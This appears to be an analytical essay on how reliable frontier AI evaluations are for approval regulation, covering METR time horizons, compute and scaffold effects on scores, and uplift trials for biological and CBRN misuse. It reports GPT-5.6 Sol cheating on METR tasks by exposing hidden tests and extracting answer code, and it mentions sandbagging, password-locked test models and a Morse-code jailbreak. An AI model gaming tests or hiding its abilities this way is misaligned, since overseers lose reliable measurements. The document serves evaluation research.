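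METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the calculation. METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then runs the model and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to task length. With *t* for the length of a task, *h* for the horizon and *b* for the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*].

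The model's success rate is one half when task length *t* equals *h*. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model completes two-thirds of two-hour tasks and one-third of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only one hour.

Time Horizon 1.1, the version that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). In a later analysis of its method, METR (2026) warned that the true horizon could often be half or twice the estimate. It also found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

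The result also depends on the type of work. Most of the tasks involve software and research, and METR (2026) notes that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies. Usage data are also biased, because staff choose which tasks to give a model. But validating a surrogate requires this kind of comparison between test results and real work, and Naam's reading of it is unfavourable. Automated scoring favours tidy tasks with a clear right answer, unlike much real work.

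### One model, three horizons

METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its trial submissions. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

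METR's estimate then depended on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the work as instructed. This may understate ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding the hidden answer is a skill that could matter in a cyberattack. Discarding the attempts removes the evidence from several of the longest tasks, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

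Suppose a regulator had banned the release of models that scored above 24 hours. The model would have been under the limit by the standard rule and over it by the other two. A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the data could therefore choose whether its model passed, much as a drug company could if it chose its endpoint after the trial. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard result is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, so the choice of rule also affects whether the model looks ordinary or far ahead.

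METR did have a standard rule for scoring cheating, and it published the results under the alternatives as well. This guards against choosing a convenient figure, but METR considers none of the three figures robust. The interval under the standard rule runs from 5 to 40 hours, so even that result doesn't establish whether the model is above or below a 24-hour limit. Any cheating that METR fails to detect also counts as success. A regulator would therefore have to specify how cheating is detected as well as how it is scored. It would also have to specify the prompts and task instructions, because METR believes they can influence how often a model cheats.

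### Ceilings

Two of the three estimates are far beyond the range the tasks can measure. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite, in which no task takes a person more than 30 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, where the curve falls depends on a handful of failures. If it solved every task, the data would be consistent with any sufficiently long horizon.

The formula shows that a test gives little information about models near the top of its range. On a test of 31 tasks of 12 hours each, with a steepness of 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would solve about 24 tasks on average, and a model with an 80-hour horizon about 27. Chance alone commonly moves such a count by two or three, and a few faulty graders could do the same. A regulator could not reliably tell which of the two models exceeded a 60-hour limit.

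Faulty questions can also create a ceiling on scores. Before the June correction, the hardest tier of FrontierMath had 50 problems, 19 of which Epoch later corrected or removed. If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%. With a danger threshold of 70%, a regulator might have taken that score as evidence of safety.

Testers can raise a test's ceiling by adding harder tasks, but each addition takes more work than the last. A person needs five working weeks to attempt a 200-hour task once, so testers may have to estimate the human time instead of measuring it. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in the update,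 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks are closer to real research than fixing a bug and being graded by hidden tests, but they need human judges, which brings back the problem of agreement between graders.

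METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks in September 2026 and stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026).

### Sorting models with a crude test

A test with a low ceiling can still show that a model is above a low threshold. Suppose a regulator requires stricter security and further testing for any model with a time horizon above four hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is above that threshold under all three scoring rules, since even the lowest confidence limit is five hours. The same data were not enough to determine whether it is above a 24-hour limit.

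Many of the faults described above also do little to undermine such a finding. Tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, so a model that passes the mark despite them probably has the capability being tested. Contamination and lax graders can wrongly push a model over the mark, but testers can catch these errors by checking the successful runs. METR keeps about 85% of its suite private, which makes memorised answers less likely. A mistaken finding would make the developer spend time and money on extra testing, whereas wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm.

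The regulator would still have to decide beforehand how to treat uncertain cases. For OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The best estimate is below the four-hour threshold, but a rule based on the upper limit would place the model in the stricter class. That rule would suit a regulator that wants uncertainty to count against the developer.

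Sorting models this way justifies examining them more closely, but refusing approval would require evidence that links the score to harm. The sorting also stops being useful as models improve. Once every new frontier model exceeds four hours, the class contains all of them, and the regulator has to distinguish between them on other grounds. METR had to do something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol when it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. The scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer, and a trend drawn from past models is least reliable for a model that departs from it.

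## Experiments that vary how a model is tested

A test with sound questions and an accurate grader can still understate what a model can do, because the score also depends on how the testers run it. A model asked to break into a practice network can only describe an attack if it gets a single reply and no tools. A command line lets it try an attack and see the result, and a scaffold that stores its notes lets it keep going for hours. A better prompt may suggest a better approach, and fine-tuning may stop the model from refusing. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries will usually fail if it gets one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

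A determined user can improve all of these together, so the elicitation gap can be much larger than any one of them would suggest. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that a test with nine shortfalls would show only 39% of a model's performance if each shortfall alone preserved 90% of it. They warn that the shortfalls are not really independent, since strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Published results often lack the information readers need to judge these shortfalls. Of the academic papers Gringras and Salahshoor audited on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21% stated whether the testers had switched reasoning on.

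A test with weak elicitation lacks assay sensitivity, like a drug trial that gives patients a tenth of the usual dose. Drug companies try several doses and plot the response against the dose. AI testers can similarly vary the computing time a model gets and plot its performance against it.

### Success against computing time

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The researchers measured inference compute (the computing a model uses during a test) in tokens, the fragments of words it reads and writes. Their main experiment used five benchmarks to test three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also used earlier results from two hacking tests, which brought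 the total to 12 models.

In the main experiment, every model used the same simple scaffold. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. A run ended when the model used up its tokens, kept repeating itself, or learned that its answer was correct.

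The table shows how much the average score rose when the testers increased the token budget from the largest in common use to their own. The last column roughly converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
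| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets than usual would improve scores little on the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. That conclusion is too strong for Terminal-Bench, because they raised its budget by only about a third and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath gain is also uncertain, because it amounts to between one and two problems in a subset of 12.

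The hacking results matter most to a regulator. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models' scores were still rising at 100 million. The scores at those limits are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do, even with the simple scaffold used in the tests.

A curve that has levelled off is harder to interpret. On HealthBench, giving a single run 600 times the usual number of tokens made almost no difference. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same tokens among ten separate runs, and counted a success if any run reached a passing mark, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. The curve was flat because the models mostly repeated themselves in one long run, whereas starting again often led to a better answer.

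Some of these scores may also be too high. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later changed its answer. That rule suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, better than medical advice, where a user may be unable to pick out the right answer. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

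Newer models differed from older ones mainly in solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A budget that was adequate for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report how success changes with computing, and to compare models over the same wide range of budgets. Suppose two models each solve 40% of a test with a million tokens, but with ten million one solves 42% and the other 60%. A report at the lower budget would give them the same score, although the second is far more capable for someone who can pay for the extra computing.

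### Two scores on one day

A curve drawn with one scaffold can still miss most of the gap between a model's measured score and what it can achieve. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model explores unfamiliar games and must infer their rules and goals without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 3 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

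ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The adapted software produced the better result and also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

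Extra reasoning did not make up for the weaker software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a score of 96.7% with the adapted software and reasoning switched off, 34 points higher than with the standard software and reasoning at its maximum. A tester who used only the standard software, even at the maximum reasoning setting, would have had no sign that a much higher score was possible.

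OpenAI itself missed the effect at first. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it says it was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled the score.

The right software depends on the purpose of the test. Comparing developers requires using the same software for all of them. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the 7.8% came from the standard software, so the fair comparison was with 62.7%. A regulator trying to find out what a model can do would want the software that produces its best performance. Nobody proposes to refuse a model approval for skill at games, which is what ARC-AGI-3 tests. But a rule that capped scores on such a test at 80% without specifying the software would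 have allowed Astra under one set-up and forbidden it under the other.

### The same questions asked differently

Test conditions also affect a model's measured behavior. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied this with methods from clinical trials. He registered his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, and he fixed a margin of two percentage points within which he would treat two conditions as equivalent. He calls preregistration virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation, although drug regulators expect it.

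He tested six models from six companies on four benchmarks. One measures social bias, and another measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A third tests whether it refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound similar. The last measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinions. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model reason in steps with simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. The third, called map-reduce, had the model split each question into parts, answer them separately and combine the results.

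After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers. When the models answered directly, 75.9% of answers were safe by the benchmarks' definitions. The step-by-step and critic scaffolds changed this share by less than one percentage point, within his margin. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

Part of that drop came from how the scaffold presented the questions. Most were multiple-choice, and the parts it split them into usually lacked the answer options. Suppose a question asks whether a nurse or an engineer started an argument, and one option is "cannot be determined". A model that sees only a fragment without that option may guess. When Gringras restored the options in a smaller experiment, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth regained nothing. He also tried a commercial version of map-reduce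 that included the original question with every part. On the same 50 bias questions, one model lost 4 points with that version and 28 with his own. The 7.3-point drop therefore reflects one simple scaffold and shouldn't be generalized to all map-reduce scaffolds.

This led him to test the effect of question format by putting 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models resisted sycophancy in 34% of multiple-choice answers and 53% of open-ended ones. Unbiased answers rose from 94% in multiple-choice form to 99% in open-ended form, and truthful answers from 79% to 85%, but correct answers on a general-knowledge test fell from 85% to 76%. The format also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often. It was GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form (57%, against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6) and Opus in open-ended form (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2). If a regulator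 had required 50%, GPT-5.2 would have passed in both formats, but Opus would have passed only in open-ended form.

Gringras cautions that these gaps of 5 to 20 points may come partly from the marking, because a fixed program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open-ended ones. His checks found no sign that the AI judge was lenient, but he did not have people re-mark the answers blind, which he considers a stronger test. Marking mattered elsewhere in his study. An earlier version of the paper used a program that identified refusals by keywords. Compared with the AI judge he had registered, that program would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

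He also lists several departures from his plan. He used a different statistical model, added a sixth AI model, and replaced the original sycophancy questions after finding that they tested factual knowledge. A configuration error limited the length of the answers. The map-reduce result held in all 18 versions of the main analysis that he ran. It also held when he left out Opus, which had helped write the test software, although the drop shrank to 5.6 points. No independent team has yet repeated the work with its own software.

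### Why one number is not enough

A regulator might combine the four benchmarks into a single safety score and refuse any model below a certain mark. Gringras estimated how reliable such a score would be on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the differences in the score would reappear in comparable tests and 0 means that none would. His estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be anything from useless to very reliable. A regulator that places the burden of proof on the applicant needs evidence that the score is reliable, and this estimate is too uncertain to provide it, although it doesn't show that the score is worthless.

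Averages can also hide how a scaffold affects the model under review. Under map-reduce, resistance to sycophancy fell by 16.8 points for Opus and rose by 18.8 points for Meta's Llama 4 on the same questions. The average change across all five models with usable data was 0.4 points. A regulator that saw only this average would wrongly conclude that the scaffold made no difference to either model. Averaging across benchmarks hides differences in the same way. Map-reduce lowered truthfulness by 19 points and raised the score for correct refusals by 8 points, so the overall loss of 7.3 points depends on how many questions of each kind were included.

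Gringras therefore wants developers to test each model in each configuration they expect people to use, and to report results in both formats. This would multiply the work, and no developer could test every scaffold its customers might build. A regulator could limit testing to common designs and require a new test when a customer wants to use the model in a substantially different one.

His figures don't apply to the dangers that approval regulation mainly addresses. He tested proxy properties (bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal), not skill with weapons or cyberattacks, or deliberate deception. He argues that if even these well-understood properties are so sensitive to test conditions, it is an open question whether tests for catastrophic risks are reliable. That is a reason to run the same experiment on those tests before relying on them, but it doesn't show that they are unreliable.

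### What a reviewer could require

These experiments suggest that a developer who submits a clean result should also have to state the attacker budget, meaning the tokens, attempts, time, skill and access that the testers assumed an attacker would have. The budget should include whether the attacker can check answers. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, the larger budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by about 15 points for models that learned whether their answers were correct, and by 8 points for models that did not. How quickly an attacker can check depends on the task. A burglar who tries a door knows at once whether it has opened, but someone following a faulty laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks.

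A reviewer could then ask for the curve up to that budget, plus a safety margin for what the testers did not try, much as engineers design a bridge for more than its expected load. Suppose a regulator considers a score of 60% on a hacking test dangerous. The testers stop at 10 million tokens, where the model scores 35% and is gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase. If attackers might use 100 million tokens, the projected score is 45%. Adding 10 points for better scaffolds gives 55%, and the model passes. If they might use a billion, the same calculation gives 65%, and the model fails.

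The projection assumes that the curve keeps its slope, and the 10-point allowance for scaffolds is a guess. Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of software, more than three times that allowance. A regulator could base the allowance on records of how far earlier models' scores rose in the year after release, as users found better methods. A large margin leads the regulator to refuse harmless models. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, says that better measurement would reduce the need for large margins.

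Positive controls would provide more direct evidence about the testers. A developer could train copies of a model to fail at a harmless but difficult task unless the prompt contained a secret password. It would mix these copies with others that lack the skill and give them all to testers who did not know the password or which copies had the skill. The share of hidden skills the testers found would estimate their detection rate.

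If the testers found the skill in all of 20 such models, the regulator could be 95% confident that they miss it in no more than 14% of models of that sort. In the earlier example, where one model in ten was dangerous, a model those testers cleared would have at most about a 1.6% chance of being dangerous. The calculation holds only if real dangerous abilities are as easy to find as the planted ones. A skill that developers have hidden behind a password may be easier to bring out than one that nobody knows to look for, or one that a model withholds on purpose. Developers could make the controls harder by hiding skills in several ways, and by having one team plant them while another searches.

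Fine-tuning needs its own control because it can teach a model a new skill as well as reveal one it already had. Testers could check which happened by giving the same training to a weaker model that lacks the skill. If both models then succeed, the training probably taught the skill. The distinction hardly matters for a model whose weights will be public, since anyone could repeat the training.

### Whether elicitation can be complete

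Testers can arguably show they have done enough if their claim is about a particular kind of attacker. They would need to show that the curve is flat for both one long run and many short ones, that independent teams with different scaffolds reach about the same score, and that fine-tuning on good examples adds nothing. They would also need a good record on positive controls. McFadyen and colleagues found some sign that methods can converge. The newest models gained less than older ones from dividing their tokens among separate runs, and on FrontierMath three of them did slightly worse that way than in one long run. With only 12 problems, though, this is thin evidence.

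The opposing argument is that however many methods testers try, one they did not try might still succeed. Song and colleagues state that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. They cite a system that gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 also supports this view, because the company did not at first know how to get the best results from its own model.

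The second argument rules out the broad claim that a model lacks an ability, so a regulator has to rely on the narrower claim about a particular kind of attacker. But what those attackers can do will change. Once an expert publishes a better scaffold, amateurs can download it, and if computing gets cheaper, they can use more tokens for the same money. An approval based on an amateur's budget would need an expiry date, and it would have to require the developer to repeat the tests when a new method produces a large jump in scores on comparable models.

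## Randomised trials with people

A regulator worried about misuse needs to know what people can do with a model that they could not do without it. An uplift trial measures that difference. Researchers assign people at random to two groups, give one group an AI model and the other only the internet, set both the same task, and compare the results.

A randomised trial with people is the closest that AI evaluation comes to a drug trial. Because participants are assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups must come from the model. The comparison group uses only the internet, which is the right baseline because an attacker without AI would still have a search engine. The trial measures what people achieve, so their skill at using the model affects the result. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that existing tests arguably miss the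 physical obstacles to making a biological weapon, and that answering this objection probably requires uplift studies that include physical work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus, using materials chosen to be harmless. Staff taught them safety but not laboratory technique.

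An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

The team registered its primary outcome before the participants began. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups, so the staff who judged them did not know who had used AI. The participants did know, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. The team made two late changes before learning which results belonged to which group, so it could not have chosen them to suit the results. It replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers, and it lowered the pass mark for one task to match what its own staff could achieve with the supplies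 provided.

The primary outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This evidence is weaker because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways, and because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes.

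The team then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with AI would succeed at a typical task about 1.4 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The team chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it only suggests a modest benefit.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave usable instructions for some tasks but often made errors in others, and a novice had little chance of noticing the errors.

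### How large an effect the trial could miss

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group completed the tasks, so the trial lost much of its power (its chance of detecting a real effect).

For two equal groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately

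(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. If *p*₁ is 6.6% and *p*₂ is 22%, the formula gives 77. A trial of this size could therefore reliably detect a rise from 6.6% only if the rate more than tripled, to roughly 22%.

The trial used a one-sided exact test, with groups of 77 and 76. Applying that test to every possible pair of results gives almost the same answer, just over 21%. If AI had doubled the success rate to 13%, the trial would have failed to detect it about seven times in ten. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group needed 13 for a significant result. Hong and colleagues estimate a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 17%, but with the exact test the chance is nearer 60%. They acknowledge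 that the trial was underpowered.

"No significant difference" therefore does not mean that the models were safe. The ratio between the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. A regulator could borrow the non-inferiority design from medicine and decide beforehand how much uplift it would accept. If it required evidence that AI less than doubles the success rate, and AI in fact made no difference, a trial would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of producing that evidence. That trial would be nearly five times as large as this one.

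The absolute numbers are more reassuring. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which puts the 95% upper limit on the group's success rate at about 13%. Most similar novices using similar models would therefore not have finished in eight weeks, although the danger also depends on how many people try and how long they persist.

The trial also lacked a positive control, such as a third group that could consult an experienced biologist. If that group had rarely finished the tasks as well, the tasks would have been too hard for the trial to detect help from any adviser.

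A task can also be too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small study in which volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol, which left AI little room to help. The paper argues that such studies should aim to describe how AI changes what people do, rather than try to settle with a single statistical test whether uplift occurred. That is sensible advice for researchers, but a regulator still has to decide whether to grant approval.

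### Written answers and written plans

Most uplift studies assess people's written answers rather than their laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, but the result was very different. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with available expert scores, the novices with AI outscored the experts.

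The design was only partly random. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with a science background each did only one or the other. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people more skilled at using AI might have gained more.

Scores on biology questions are a surrogate endpoint for performance in the laboratory. The two studies suggest that AI can greatly improve these scores without improving laboratory performance as much. They cannot show how the two outcomes are related, because they tested different people on different tasks. Validating the surrogate would require trials that measure both outcomes with several models of different strength.

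The largest study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested an unreleased model at Amazon with 527 non-experts. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group planned an attack with the model and another with only the internet. A third planned without the model on one day and revised its plans with the model on the next. Experts rated the written plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which had involved AI.

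The team defined "material uplift" before it collected the data. The model had to make a statistically significant difference of at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure, after correction for the number of comparisons, and had to do so for both new and revised plans. The model met this definition in the radiological domain but not in the other three. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and reports that the changed model no longer crossed the thresholds. Of all these studies, this one is the closest to how an approval decision would work, because the threshold was set in advance and the model was changed and retested after it failed.

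However, the definition suits a developer better than a regulator, because each added condition makes a false alarm less likely and a missed effect more likely. In the chemical domain, the model improved the practical side of revised plans, but not enough to meet the definition. The study also had no group that revised plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second day. Gupta and colleagues say they balanced the groups by participants' experience with AI, but their main text does not mention random assignment.

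Developers used to run few trials of their own. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one trial across seven developers, run by Anthropic with groups of 8 to 10 people. Anthropic says participants in its earlier trials had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with its Claude model and some without.

By April 2026 Anthropic was testing people with more training. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the tests behind a release, describes asking biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for producing a virus. Graders counted errors that would each have made the procedure fail, out of a possible 18. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 such errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Anthropic would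 have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

| Study | People | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based biology problems | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Experts' ratings of attack plans | Material uplift in one of four domains |
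| Anthropic | 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with the internet only | Fatal errors in a written protocol | 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |

With six people in the control group, only a large effect would stand out from chance. An average is also an odd measure of danger, because a single competent attacker is enough to cause harm. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two fatal errors, which was far closer to the mark of 1.8 than the average was. In a second trial, Anthropic looked for a single success by giving ten biologists the model and up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work.

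### Time, cost and participants

Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, out of a possible 39. This came to about 22,600 hours of paid participation, and staff, equipment and supplies were additional costs. The trial with 370 people in each group would need roughly 110,000 hours. Written plans cost less to produce but are expensive to grade. At Amazon, each plan received four to six expert ratings.

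Models also change faster than trials can run. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during Hong and colleagues' trial, and the team added both to the AI group's choices. The trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. About a year after the trial ended, the gap between releases was shorter than the trial had been. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 followed 39 days later.

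A regulator could make developers wait for trials to finish. Drug companies wait years, but their molecule stays the same during that time. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the human trials on an earlier version of the model and used automated tests to argue that the released version was comparable. This is reasonable under time pressure, but the human evidence applies to the released version only to the extent that the automated tests show the two versions are comparable.

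An outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points to the same difficulty with a later model. The reviewers agreed that the model probably does not let a well-resourced team design new weapons without rare expertise. But they found that this judgement depended heavily on slow tests with few experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. They want more experts, a third-party check and new automated tests.

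No regulator could let participants carry out an attack to see whether the plan works, however much money and time were available. Gupta and colleagues call this ethical limit an irreducible property of the research. Their experts' estimates of success are forecasts that nobody will check. Harmless laboratory tasks come closer to the real outcome but leave out parts of it. For example, Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and supplies, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into a working whole.

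When a task is harmless, a trial can measure performance on the task itself. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised study in which researchers reproduced the computations in published papers, with and without an AI agent. The agents saved time and helped people get past obstacles, and the effect was statistically significant with only five participants and 20 papers. Even in this study, there were no verified answers to check the reproductions against.

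The participants differ from attackers as well. Volunteers paid by the hour may care less about succeeding than someone who wants to kill. The rules of the laboratory trial forbade studying at home, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. An attacker could study at night, work in a team or build better software around the model. A trial with novices also provides little evidence about how much AI would help people who are already skilled. The broadcaster WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but no longer regards the evidence as certain for its current models. A null result among undergraduates using the 2025 models does not address that concern.

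Control groups are also getting harder to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these evaluations, warns that search engines now contain AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. AI use in the control group makes the two groups more alike, so the trial understates the uplift. In the laboratory trial, staff blocked AI tools on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

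### Standards for uplift trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper from May 2026, proposes common rules for the field. Its 33 guidelines rest on five principles. The outcome should capture the ability that matters. Any difference between the groups should come only from the AI. Researchers should say which people, tasks and models the result applies to. The statistics should be strong enough to support the conclusion, and outsiders should be able to check and repeat the work.

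The paper distinguishes four levels of that last principle. Researchers can disclose what they did, share their data and code, have an independent party verify them, or have the study repeated. Hong and colleagues published their plan and code, which puts them at about the second level. A strict repeat of their study would need new participants but the same mid-2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

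The paper also offers a template for stating results. For the laboratory trial, the statement would be roughly that, among 153 novices in the Boston area, access to mid-2025 models changed completion of the core tasks by about −1.4 percentage points over eight weeks compared with the internet alone, and that any wider claim needs more evidence. A regulator that required this form, with the confidence interval added, would be less likely to mistake a narrow result for a general finding of safety.

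One of the guidelines would work against a regulator. It calls for a *p*-value below 0.005, ten times stricter than usual, before researchers claim a new effect of AI. This prevents false claims that AI helps people, which suits a study of a teaching tool. In a safety trial, missing a real effect is the worse mistake. To keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the stricter level, the laboratory trial would have needed a success rate of more than 25% in the AI group, instead of about 21%. A regulator would do better to ask how much uplift the data rule out, and the paper's emphasis on confidence intervals would help answer that.

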